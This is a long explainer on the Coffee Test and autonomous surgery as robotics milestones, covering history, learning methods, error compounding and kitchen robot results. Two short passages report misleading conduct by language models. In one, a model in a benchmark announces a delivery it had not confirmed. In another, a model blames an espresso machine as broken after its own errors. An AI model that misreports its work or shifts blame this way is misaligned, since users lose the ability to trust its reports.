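# The Coffee Test and the First Autonomous Appendectomy as Measures of Progress in Robotics

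## The two milestones and the terms needed to discuss them

The Coffee Test requires a robot to enter a home it has never been in, find what it needs there and make a cup of coffee without human help. The first autonomous appendectomy would be the first removal of a human appendix by a robot whose movements no surgeon steers. People do both every day. Much of the appeal of these milestones is that a newspaper could report a robot's first success at either in one sentence.

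A milestone is a single event whose first occurrence serves as a sign of progress. It records only whether the event has happened and, if so, when. Before the first success, a robot that spills the last spoonful of coffee counts the same as one that cannot get through the front door. Afterwards, one lucky run counts the same as a machine that never fails. A score, by contrast, can show improvement long before a robot works well. For example, a laboratory might test its robot in a hundred kitchens and get coffee in 62 of them, up from 40 the year before. But a milestone is easier to understand because it has no scale, and if the rules are clear, people who disagree about much else in AI can still agree on whether it has been reached.

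### How a doubt became a test

The Coffee Test is usually credited to Steve Wozniak, the engineer who co-founded Apple. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes it as "often attributed" to him. A question on the prediction market Manifold about whether any robot will be able to pass the test before 2029 describes it as a benchmark he proposed.

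In 2007, Wozniak described something he thought robots would not do, which was to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. He made the remark in an interview that *PC World* published on July 19 of that year, and three later accounts paraphrase it with slightly different force. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) says he "expressed doubt" that any robot would ever do this. *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a blog post from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit best known for its interest in nanotechnology, says he "opined" that there would never be such a robot. *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the remark as a prediction. None of the three accounts says that he set a task or laid down rules.

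In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draft a roadmap toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. They wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded, single-purpose program could not. The classic candidate was the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation, but critics consider it both too hard and a test of the wrong thing, since the program has to fool a judge. One participant turned Wozniak's "never" into a procedure, "The Wozniak Test", which he described in the Foresight Institute post a few days later. He was very probably J. Storrs Hall, a scientist and author, because the post is a first-person account and Hall is the only one of the 2012 paper's twelve authors who listed a Foresight address.

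Adams and colleagues printed the procedure almost word for word. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment. It rings or knocks, explains itself to whoever answers and goes in once invited. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot then has to find the kitchen, locate supplies and equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The paper's example tasks also include responding sensibly if the robot has knocked on the wrong door or the householder does not want it inside, and knowing that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not.

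The post and the paper describe the test differently, and the difference matters for all later claims about it. The post recommends coffee-making as a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body. The phrase, Latin for "bridge of asses", is the old nickname of an early theorem in Euclid where weak students got stuck, with most of geometry still ahead of them. In the paper, the same sentence calls the task a "Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI", which is closer to a final examination than a first hurdle. Adams and colleagues did not explain the change. It also fits poorly with their next sentence, which presents the test as a single special case of a much broader one, the employment test of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. Nilsson held that real human-level AI could automate most paid work.

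Their case for the test rests largely on cost. An engineer could load a robot with a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but scripting the hand movements for each machine, counter and coffee tin would cost too much. A blunter version of the argument, in the Foresight Institute post, is that anyone who merely wanted coffee from a robot would do better to build a coffeemaker into it. On this argument, the only economical way to pass is to give the robot a general ability to learn household chores, which it could use for other chores too. The argument holds as long as nobody wants to pass the test for its own sake, but once the test is famous, a company might well find coffee-specific training worth the money.

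The paper claims less for the coffee test than the test's later reputation suggests. The test was one of seven scenarios, which also included learning unfamiliar video games and working through a grade-school reading curriculum. Adams and colleagues conceded that their roadmap gave no rigorous way to assess "the percentage of progress" toward AGI. They preferred to judge by breadth, and thought it fair to claim very substantial progress for a system that did well on tasks from half of their competency areas, in several scenarios.

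MIRI used the shorter name "coffee test" for a shorter version of the task, which it credited to a 2012 piece by Ben Goertzel and his colleagues. Goertzel had organised the Tennessee meeting with Itamar Arel. In this version, the robot goes into an average American house and figures out how to make coffee, which includes identifying the machine, working out the buttons and finding the coffee in the cabinet. It leaves out the doorbell, the householder's taste and serving the coffee in another room. Of four possible working definitions of AGI, MIRI ranked this one as seemingly the second easiest, harder than a version of the Turing test but easier than earning a university degree as a robot or passing Nilsson's employment test.

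Wozniak did issue a challenge of his own in 2015. Weber (2015), in *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*, reported from a trade show in Chicago that Wozniak dared some entrepreneur to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee, and suggested it as a goal for a 15-year-old inventor. He also expected humanoid robots to become common in homes and factories soon, which is far from "never". The usual attribution is therefore wrong about 2007 and about the rules, but partly true for 2015. His challenge specified his own house, whereas the Wozniak Test requires the home of someone unconnected with the builders.

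### The appendectomy

An appendectomy is the surgical removal of the appendix, a narrow pouch that hangs from the start of the large intestine. Surgeons usually remove it because it is inflamed, a condition called appendicitis that roughly one person in twelve develops at some point in life. They usually operate laparoscopically, working through a few small incisions with long, thin instruments and a camera that shows the inside of the abdomen on a screen. Appendectomy is among the most common emergency operations in the world.

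The appendectomy is an appealing marker because it is routine. Surgeons learn it early in their training, its steps follow a familiar order, and it is clear afterwards whether the appendix is out. But it is still surgery on a living person, whose soft tissue shifts and bleeds, and inflammation can hide the structures a surgeon uses as landmarks. The Coffee Test is hard for a robot mainly because it has to work in many different places, where a mistake might only spill coffee on the counter. The appendectomy is hard mainly because a mistake such as cutting the bowel can kill the patient.

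An operation still counts as autonomous if a surgeon stands at the table with a hand on the stop button, but not if the surgeon has to take over the instruments to finish it. Much of the recent research on autonomous surgery concerns another common operation, gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy), so the first organ a robot removes from a patient unaided may well not be an appendix.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

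Most ten-year-olds can make coffee reliably after a little practice. Adams and colleagues estimated that a week of demonstrations and practice in different homes would prepare a child for the vast majority of kitchens. The reason for using a child's chore to test machine intelligence goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar points in the same decade, and the pattern is now called Moravec's paradox.

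The usual explanation is evolutionary. Seeing, grasping and walking are the product of millions of years of selection, and people do them so easily that they cannot say how. Arithmetic and chess are recent, and people do them slowly, in steps they can at least partly describe. A programmer can turn those steps into code, but nobody can describe the steps for finding the handle of a mug at the back of a dark cupboard.

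People also misjudge what a machine's success would mean. According to MIRI, Newell and his coauthors wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could not apply that skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming.

Household chores are the other half of the pattern. In an explainer on the Coffee Test, the Queensland Brain Institute listed turning on a tap, folding a towel, and finding and picking up an object as things that computers struggled with. It said that a humanoid such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas was already agile enough for housework, but that robots were bad at making sense of their surroundings. The Coffee Test reflects an older meaning of AGI that included physical tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific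 American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world as it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

An appendectomy is hard for people, but Moravec's paradox does not imply that it will be easy for machines. Much of a surgeon's years of training goes into knowledge and judgement, while holding slippery tissue without tearing it requires the same hand-eye skills that make coffee-making difficult for robots. The paradox is a rule of thumb about where human intuition goes wrong, and it cannot be used to predict when robots will reach either milestone.

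### Who is in control, and how a robot learns

A robot is autonomous when it senses, decides and acts without a person steering its movements. If someone moves a mug while a robot arm is reaching for it, an autonomous arm detects the change through its camera and corrects its path. Autonomy comes in degrees, and in surgery, researchers describe it in levels, from a robot under a surgeon's complete control to one that performs a whole operation alone.

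Teleoperation is the remote control of a robot by a person. In surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and the instruments inside the patient copy the surgeon's hand movements. Most of what hospitals call robotic surgery works this way, so appendectomies performed with these machines do not count toward the milestone. On video, a teleoperated robot making coffee can look identical to an autonomous one because the operator is out of view. Researchers who study how people use computers have long run experiments in which a hidden operator plays the part of the machine, known as Wizard of Oz experiments. Adams and colleagues let hidden staff stand in for speech recognition and scene analysis in one of their other scenarios, a virtual student in a high-school class, but the Wozniak Test makes no such allowance.

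Teleoperation is also a source of training data. In imitation learning, engineers train a robot's control program on recordings of people doing the task. For example, a person might steer a robot arm to pour water from a jug a hundred times while a computer records the camera image and the person's movement at each fraction of a second. Training then adjusts a neural network until it produces nearly the recorded movement for each image. After that, the network controls the arm without a person. The method suits the skills Moravec had in mind, since nobody has to put them into words. It works poorly in situations that the recordings rarely cover. If the jug slips and none of the hundred recordings shows a slipping jug, the network has little data to guide its response, and one bad movement can lead to a situation even less like its training data.

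A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Given a picture of a kitchen counter and the words "put the blue mug under the spout", it produces a stream of small commands for the arm and gripper. If the instruction changes to "put the blue mug in the sink", the same network produces different commands from the same picture. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from large collections of images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Because of the earlier training, the model can connect the word "mug" with many kinds of mug before the robot has handled one.

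Transfer means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot that has practised on the drawers of twenty kitchens and then opens a drawer in a twenty-first has transferred its skill to a new place. The Coffee Test requires transfer because the kitchen must be unfamiliar, so the robot cannot rely on a map made beforehand. Google's driverless car did rely on such maps. According to MIRI, Google built it with the help of "cheats" such as mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country in high precision. In an appendectomy, surgeons can standardise the operating theatre, the instruments and the order of the steps, and they can scan the patient in advance, but the position of the appendix and the state of the tissue around it still vary between patients.

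## The steps of making coffee in an unfamiliar home

In remarks quoted on the personal website Charcoal Design, Wozniak described the task as walking to a house, opening the door properly, going the wrong way, turning back, finding the kitchen and detecting what might be a coffee machine. He reckoned that people spend ten or twenty years learning all this. His list ends before most of the handling of objects begins. A fuller list has eight steps: enter, find the kitchen, identify the coffee maker, find coffee and a filter, find a mug, add water, load and brew, and pour and serve.

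### From the doorbell to the cup

At the front door, the robot has to find the bell or knocker, work out whether the person who answers has invited it in, and get over the threshold. Some homes have steps and a heavy door that swings shut by itself. If the robot rings at the wrong house, it only has to apologize, but steps can stop a wheeled robot at the very start because the rules of the Wozniak Test forbid anyone to lift it.

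The quickest way to find the kitchen is to ask, which the rules allow. The robot then has to turn directions such as "second on the left, past the stairs" into a route. Without directions, it has to recognise a kitchen from a strip of worktop behind a half-open door, choose which door to try and remember which ones it has tried. Entering the wrong room only delays the robot, but falling down the cellar stairs probably ends the attempt.

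Identifying the coffee maker mostly involves looking and deciding, but every later step depends on it. The home may have a drip machine, a pod machine, a cafetière (a glass jug with a plunger), a stovetop pot, or just a kettle and a jar of instant coffee. The equipment might be in a cupboard, so the robot may have to open a few doors to find it. The robot can easily correct a wrong guess until it puts water or coffee into the wrong object.

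The type of coffee machine determines what the robot must look for next. A drip machine usually needs ground coffee and a paper filter, a cafetière needs no paper, and a pod machine accepts only pods of the right shape. The robot has to read labels, including those of brands it may not know, and decide when to stop searching and ask. It also has to open drawers and cupboards. Some drawers have a child-safety catch that the robot must press while pulling, and some cupboard doors have no handle and spring open after a push. Even an ordinary hinged door is awkward because the handle moves along an arc. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that pulled a microwave door in a series of straight lines and got it only partly open. The robot can undo mistakes such as opening the wrong cupboard or taking out the wrong jar, but it cannot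 easily return spilled coffee grounds to the tin.

The robot has to find a mug, and the hard part is often getting it out from behind wine glasses. It has to judge whether the mug is clean and short enough to fit under the spout, then grip it firmly enough to lift it without knocking over anything nearby. If the mug is dirty, the robot can choose another, but breaking one leaves broken china on the floor even if there are other mugs to use.

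To add water, the robot has to find the tank, remove it or bring water to it, work the tap and judge when to stop. Some taps lift or twist, and others respond to a hand in front of a sensor. If the tank is empty, the only sign may be a light that blinks after the robot presses the start button. The robot can easily correct this if it connects the light with the tank. It can also pour out excess water, unless the water has already reached the machine's electrical parts.

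Loading and brewing differ most from home to home. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of how people react to robot errors, a robot switched on a capsule machine, opened the lid, put in the capsule, placed a cup, pressed a button and delivered the coffee. The researchers had built special dispensers so that it could grasp the capsules and cups, which ordinary kitchens don't have. With the bean machine in *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for robots, the robot instead puts the cup under the outlet, pours in beans, sets down the bag, operates the machine and takes the cup away. The order of the steps matters with both machines. If a robot presses the button before placing the cup, the coffee spills onto the counter. The robot could wipe up and start again, but a capsule machine would need a new capsule.

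Before serving the coffee, the robot has to ask about milk and sugar and, if it used a drip machine or a cafetière, pour a cup. It then has to carry the hot, open cup into another room, find the householder, put the cup down and let go. Mistakes have the worst consequences at this stage, because a stumble in the hallway can scald someone, whereas the same stumble on the way in would only have delayed the robot by a few seconds.

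### Planning, moving and handling

The eight steps require a robot to know what to do next, move through the home, and handle objects. A robot can be good at one of these and poor at another. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports 100 robot attempts at simulated household tasks of two to fifteen steps, of which 81 failed. It attributes each failure to the earliest error from which the robot never recovered. Planning errors accounted for 21.0% of failures, navigation and positioning errors for 25.9%, and handling errors for 53.1%.

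The planning failures often happened because the robot lost track of what it had already done. In many of the navigation failures, the robot reached the right part of the room but parked where its arm could not do the next job. A person shifts half a step to reach a cupboard without noticing, but a robot needs a way to check whether it can reach the handle before it tries.

These shares probably understate the trouble with handling, because a robot that fails before reaching the kitchen never tries to handle anything there. When Wang, Li and colleagues added aids for planning, memory and positioning, successes rose from 19 to 47 in 100, and handling caused 47 of the 53 remaining failures. Six of the 17 attempts that had originally failed because of bad planning now got further but failed at handling.

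The balance also depends on the system. *DROM* (2026) pairs a language model with a separate program that generates arm movements. The language model was the largest source of failure, choosing a wrong sequence of skills in 16.8% of attempts, while only 0.4% failed because the arm's planned path was impossible. The tasks and robots differ too much for a direct comparison, so neither set of figures shows what share of a particular robot's coffee-making failures would come from each source.

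### Why hands are the hard part

A person feels a mug begin to slip before it has visibly moved, and feels the click when the lid of a pod machine locks. A robot that relies on cameras gets neither signal, and its own hand often blocks the view at the moment of contact. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) reports that once an object is hidden or out of view, the control program of a humanoid robot that works mainly by vision has no signal that the object is still there. Touch sensors would help, but the program must also learn what their readings mean for a paper filter, a wet handle and a full jug.

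A robot can't grip a liquid, and the flow lags behind the movement of the pot. When a camera shows that the mug is nearly full, more coffee is already leaving the spout, so the robot has to stop pouring early. How early depends on the spout, the fill level and the speed of the tilt. The Foresight Institute post cites pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup as a case where the robot may have to adjust its movements continuously as it watches the result.

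Glass and clear plastic are hard for a robot to locate, even before it touches them. Many robots measure distance with depth cameras, which compare two views or send out infrared light and analyse what comes back. Light passes through glass and bends, so the camera may report the distance to the wall behind a jug, or no distance at all. The same problem affects both a clear water tank and the water line inside it.

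A robot using an unfamiliar coffee machine has to work out what the controls do and how to handle them. A knob might turn, push or do both, and a button might need a tap or a three-second hold. According to Popular Science's *Robobarista can learn how operate your coffee machine*, Cornell University's Robobarista used a neural network, instruction manuals and a database of demonstrations from online volunteers and paid workers to work out how to operate machines that were new to it. Manuals can show which way a lever moves but give little information about how hard to pull it.

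### A language model with a person for hands

Researchers can test the planning without building a robot. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user philh described acting as the hands of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Starting inside the front door of a London flat, philh sent the model a photograph, followed its written instruction and sent another photograph, repeating this until there was coffee.

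The model sent Phil into three wrong rooms before the kitchen, in part because it had apparently mistaken a lab coat on a door for a washing machine. In the kitchen, it identified a saucepan as an electric kettle, a blue Thermos mug as a French press and cocoa powder as instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee stood beside the cocoa. It asked for a photograph of the jar before going on, which exposed the mistake. The kettle was on a counter that none of the photographs showed, and the model never asked for wide shots of the room. It eventually settled for boiling water in the saucepan.

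The gas hob was the most worrying part. Phil turned the knob as instructed and reported hearing gas but seeing no flame. The model correctly told Phil to turn it off immediately, but then had Phil light the gas with a lighter, although the hob had an ignition button. It also chose the back right burner without noticing that the pan was on the front right. Phil eventually moved the pan. Phil added milk and sugar without being told to, and the result was "a perfectly okay mug of coffee".

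One commenter counted three mistakes that the model could not have recovered from without human help: one in finding the kitchen, one with the burner, and one in which it mistook what looked like salt for milk bottles. The commenter guessed that an experienced person would need seven minutes for the whole job, which gives one such failure per 2.3 minutes of human work. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 1.6 minutes. The commenter gave a range of 33 seconds to 8 minutes and called the data "extremely bad".

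Other readers tried it in their own kitchens. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview reportedly made no real mistakes in a smaller, tidier flat. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 later took six minutes and made one mistake, leaving out the step of opening the kettle before turning on the tap, but that kitchen was next to the entrance. Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both failed for another reader. One of them repeatedly pointed to the wrong button on an espresso machine, then suggested telling the machine's owner, who was the person typing, that it was broken. The models can't be ranked from these reports because the homes and machines differed and there were only one or two runs each, but the results suggest that Sonnet 4.5's blunders don't reflect a limit on language models in general.

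A trial like this is better at revealing bad planning than at proving good planning. The model chose the wrong burner despite having a capable person to carry out its instructions, and a robot following the same instructions would have heated an empty ring. Success is harder to interpret because Phil also supplied judgement. Phil admitted to some generous help, such as saying that no kettle was visible and guessing what a muddled direction meant. The model was also lucky that every cupboard, shelf or drawer Phil photographed contained what they were looking for. It only had to write "open the jar", whereas a robot would have had to open it. The trial also didn't compare the model with a person giving the instructions, and one reader who gives technical support for industrial equipment thought such a comparison would be closer than people expect.

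*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) was a more controlled test of planning. Language models controlled a small wheeled robot with no arms and had to deliver butter in a real building, a job split into separate tasks. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, compared with 95% for people steering the robot with the same tools. When the recipient had left the expected spot, every model failed to notice and ask where they were. One model announced a delivery and drove off to its charger six seconds later. A robot serving coffee in another room could fail in the same ways. But each model had only five tries per task, and the 40% is out of date as a measure of what language models can do because the models date from 2025.

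### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and success at one step has no effect on the others. Its chance of completing all n steps is then pⁿ. For eight steps at 90% each, that is about 43%, so a robot that looks reliable in a demonstration of any single step would fail to make coffee more often than not.

Counting eight steps also understates the task, because "load and brew" alone contains at least five movements. If each of the eight steps consists of five actions, the robot must succeed at 40 actions in a row. With a 99% success rate per action, it would finish only about 67% of the time.

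The robot is more likely to succeed if it can notice an error and try again. If it checks each attempt perfectly and can make up to k attempts, a step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Allowing one retry raises the success rate from 90% to 99% for each step and from 43% to 92% for the whole task.

A robot can rarely check perfectly whether a step has worked. A computer program usually reports whether a command has succeeded, but a gripper may stop moving whether it has closed on a mug or on air. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of a judge that is right with probability α. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it ends in confirmed success with probability pα. The robot tries again whenever the judge reports failure, rightly or wrongly, which has probability r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α. Over k attempts, the chance of a confirmed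 success is pα(1 + r + … + rᵏ⁻¹). The paper's own judge, a vision-language model looking at camera images, was right 93.3% of the time on average. The last column below applies the formula to eight steps with a single retry, with the judge's accuracy rounded to 93%.

| Success per step | No retry | One retry, perfect judge | One retry, judge right 93% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 92% | 77% |
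| 95% | 66% | 98% | 87% |
| 99% | 92% | 99.9% | 95% |

More attempts help up to a point. For a five-step task at 80% per step, Wang, Wang and colleagues calculated that allowing up to five attempts per step would raise overall success from 33% to 91%. But *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) points out that wrongly judging a step a failure wastes at most the remaining retries, while wrongly judging it a success sends the robot on to a step whose preconditions are missing, such as brewing into a mug that is not there. All the errors that Wang, Wang and colleagues found in their judge were false successes. *Agentic Robot* (2025) found that a robot control model with no check often carried on after an incomplete step.

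One weak step can also greatly reduce the chance of completing the whole task. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, a robot had a 30% chance of inserting a strawberry at each attempt. Three attempts would raise that to 66% and six to 88%, which is still lower than the success rate of a robot that gets a step right 90% of the time at the first attempt.

These formulas assume that a second attempt is independent of the first, but a robot that pushes a lever sideways when it should lift it will fail again if it repeats the push. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) proves a version of this for a robot that always makes the same choice from the same information. If a failed attempt doesn't change the information the robot uses to choose its strategy, unlimited retries cannot raise its chance of success above the chance that its first choices were all correct. To do better, the robot has to record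 what it tried. Retries also don't help after a failure that the robot can't undo, such as spilling the coffee on the carpet.

Steps also affect one another. Wang, Li and colleagues' robot had a success rate of 80% on single skills. If the steps were independent, it would have averaged 41% on their longer tasks, but it managed only 19%. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, the separate success rates for going through a door and walking to an object implied that the robot would do one after the other 89% of the time in simulation, but it succeeded 71% of the time. The robot sometimes came through the door facing the wrong way, with the object out of view.

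Dependence between steps can also raise the success rate for the whole task. Suppose a robot never fails in tidy, well-lit kitchens and succeeds at 80% of steps in cluttered ones, with half of all homes in each group. Its average is 90% per step, which would give 43% for the eight-step task if the steps were independent, but it actually completes the task 58% of the time. It makes coffee every time in the tidy homes and about one time in six in the others, so a successful demonstration in one kitchen could be very weak evidence that the robot would succeed in another.

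## What robots have done in kitchens so far

### The Edinburgh robot

In March 2025, Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh described a robot arm called ELLMER, short for "embodied large-language-model-enabled robot", in *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks*. A user told it they were tired, had friends coming for cake, and wanted a hot drink and a plate with an animal drawn on it. The robot chose to make coffee, found a mug, scooped coffee into it, poured in hot water and then decorated the plate. The work may date from 2024 or earlier, because *Enabling robots to follow abstract instructions and complete complex dynamic tasks* (2024) describes what appears to be the same robot.

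ELLMER's arm has seven joints, a two-fingered gripper and a wrist sensor that measures force and twist. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, receives the request and a picture of the scene and divides the job into steps. It then uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation, searching a library of sample programs for movements such as scooping, pouring and opening doors, and adapting the relevant ones into a new program for the arm. The finished program responds to the camera and the force sensor without calling GPT-4 for every movement. The researchers capped the hand's speed at 5 centimetres per second and its pushing force at 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water.

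Mon-Williams and colleagues tested the library separately from the arm. They had a language model write 80 requests that a person might make, then scored the resulting plans for faithfulness, a measure of accuracy that penalises invented details. GPT-4 scored 0.88 when it looked up samples and 0.74 when its instructions contained the entire library. These scores apply only to the written plans and don't measure how often the arm would succeed.

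The vision program recognises objects by name and estimates their positions, but it takes about three seconds per update. The force sensor gives 100 readings per second and still works when the gripper blocks the camera's view. When the arm lowers a mug, a peak in the upward force shows that the mug has reached the counter. When the arm pours, the kettle gets lighter, and the program calculates the mass of water poured from Δm ≈ ΔF/g, where ΔF is the drop in the force needed to hold the kettle up and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a slow tilt, the error was about 5.4 grams per 100 grams. Faster pouring increased the error because the formula assumes that nothing is accelerating.

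If no mug is in view, GPT-4 can add a step for opening a drawer or cupboard. The arm pulls on the handle, and the program uses force readings to guide the pull. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), the robot worked out how to open drawers with mechanisms it had never encountered. But Mon-Williams and colleagues note that they had given the system prior knowledge of how to use the kettle, the spoon and the door handle. The robot therefore probably already had information about where to grip and only had to learn how the drawer moved. Learning this by pulling would help in an unfamiliar kitchen, though not with a drawer that has no handle.

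The team reports that the robot completed the job in "one shot" and that each task takes up to four minutes, but gives no success rate for repeated attempts at making coffee. The closest figures are for the vision program, which found the team's white cup every time under the experimental conditions, about 90% of the time with 20% to 30% of the cup hidden, and only about 20% of the time with 80% to 90% hidden. In pilot work, the program also confused objects with similar shapes and misidentified some that were absent from its training data. A mug at the back of a stranger's cupboard could be both partly hidden and absent from the training data.

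ELLMER leaves out much of the Coffee Test. The researchers laid out the kitchen themselves and restricted the robot's hand to a space about 1.1 metres deep, 0.6 metres wide and 1 metre high. The robot didn't have to come in through a front door, find the kitchen or carry a full cup to another room. It used a jar and a kettle, so it didn't need to operate a coffee machine or fit a filter. Its spoken plan went straight from scooping coffee to pouring hot water, which suggests somebody had already filled and heated the kettle.

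Other robots with language models have done different parts of the job. *Being-0* (2025) describes a humanoid that looked for a coffee machine in a robotics laboratory, carried a cup to it and set the cup in place. ELLMER cannot search or move around in this way. In *ROS-LLM* (2024), the researchers asked their robot "can you make me a coffee", but had to supply a detailed recipe because their small open-source language model could not plan the job without one. ELLMER needed no recipe from the user, although its library of movements served a similar purpose.

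### Chores in unfamiliar homes

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has worked on the problem the Edinburgh team set aside, which is how to make a robot useful in a home it has never seen. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that controlled robots as they cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. The robots had two arms with simple grippers, a wheeled base, a body that could move up and down, and four cameras. The model sent target positions and speeds to the arms and wheels 50 times a second, with no separate program to plan paths or detect collisions.

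The company recorded about 400 hours of these mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from arms fixed to surfaces in other homes, from various robots in laboratories, and from pictures and text on the web. One of the laboratory tasks was grinding coffee beans. In the second phase, the company concentrated on data from homes and added sessions in which people talked a robot through a chore, one instruction at a time. The finished model generates similar instructions itself. Given the command to put the dishes in the sink, it first generates a smaller task, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for that task.

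Black and colleagues tested the model in three real homes that it had not trained in. The robots put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. Many of the chores took two to five minutes, and each reported score is an average of ten trials. The researchers report consistent success, but the scores are roughly the percentage of steps a robot completed, so a robot that moved half of the dishes would get about 50%. Partial credit is fair for tidying but not for an all-or-nothing task such as the Coffee Test.

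To measure how much the variety of training homes matters, the researchers also trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version with 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes, so being in an unfamiliar home made little difference for these chores. A version trained in the test homes but without the data from other robots and the web did significantly worse.

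The robot still made mistakes that would matter a lot when making coffee. It had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and could not physically open some cabinets. Its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It could also get distracted and repeatedly open and close the same drawer. Black and colleagues suggest that a better memory would help it move between rooms and remember where things are, both of which the Coffee Test requires. When GPT-4, an off-the-shelf language model, chose the smaller tasks, the robot did worse than with any other planning method the researchers tried.

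### The espresso robot

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported on a robot that makes espresso (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π*0.6*, 2025). The robot had two arms on a fixed mount and three cameras, and it used a commercial espresso machine. To make a double espresso, it picked up the portafilter (the metal basket with a handle that holds the coffee), ground beans into it, pressed the coffee down, locked the portafilter into the machine, brought over a cup, brewed the coffee and served it. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter.

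After general training, the robot first learned the espresso task by imitating demonstrations, then made its own attempts. Staff labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and in some of them an expert took over by remote control to correct a mistake. A second network learned from the demonstrations and attempts to predict how far the robot was from finishing. The reward is −1 for each time step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. The value of the current situation o, written V(o), is the predicted total of future rewards, so when success is likely, it is roughly minus the number of steps remaining.

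This makes it possible to judge a short stretch of movement without waiting for the coffee. Over N steps, the advantage of what the robot did is

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ), with n = N.

Suppose the network predicts that the task will take 600 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 530. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is 70 − 50 = 20. If the robot fumbles the portafilter and the network still predicts 590 steps, the advantage is 10 − 50 = −40. The training program labels a movement positive if its advantage is above a threshold or if it is a human correction, and negative otherwise. The robot's control model trains on both kinds of movement with their labels. When the robot is in use, the engineers set the model's input label to positive so that it produces movements of that kind.

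Practice more than doubled the number of successful espresso drinks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version that had learned only from recordings. The final success rate was above 90%, which would require a success rate of about 98.5% on each of the job's seven parts if they were independent and equally hard. Amin and colleagues also had the robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. They say the training was not fully autonomous, since people had to label the attempts, step in with corrections and reset the scene.

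All of this is much stronger evidence of reliability than ELLMER's single run. But the robot practised the task beforehand on the machine it would use, which a robot taking the Coffee Test could not do. The practice can also take too many attempts to be practical in someone's home. For assembling cardboard boxes, another task in the paper, each round consisted of 600 attempts without human help and 360 with corrections.

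Adams and colleagues argued that cost would push builders toward a general ability to learn chores. Physical Intelligence did use a general model for its espresso robot, a model the company also trained to fold laundry and build boxes, and nobody had to script the hand movements. But the company used separate data to improve performance on each job. Excellent espresso can therefore be evidence that the training method is general, but it doesn't show that the robot has learned chores in general.

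Physical Intelligence also does not rely on the force sensing that helped ELLMER pour. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of an informal robot contest said he had expected tasks such as inserting a key to need force sensors. When he visited the company, he learned that its robots worked entirely by vision, after hundreds of demonstrations of a task. Robots may therefore need touch less than it seems, at least for tasks that a company can demonstrate hundreds of times.

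### How close household robots are to being useful

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how well robots do 14 tasks for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. For each task, they looked for the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and considered its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new places and objects. They assigned each task to one of five stages.

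| Stage | What robots have achieved | Examples in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling furniture |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Tidying a bedroom, folding laundry |
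| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or for a limited purpose | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality | Picking items in a warehouse |

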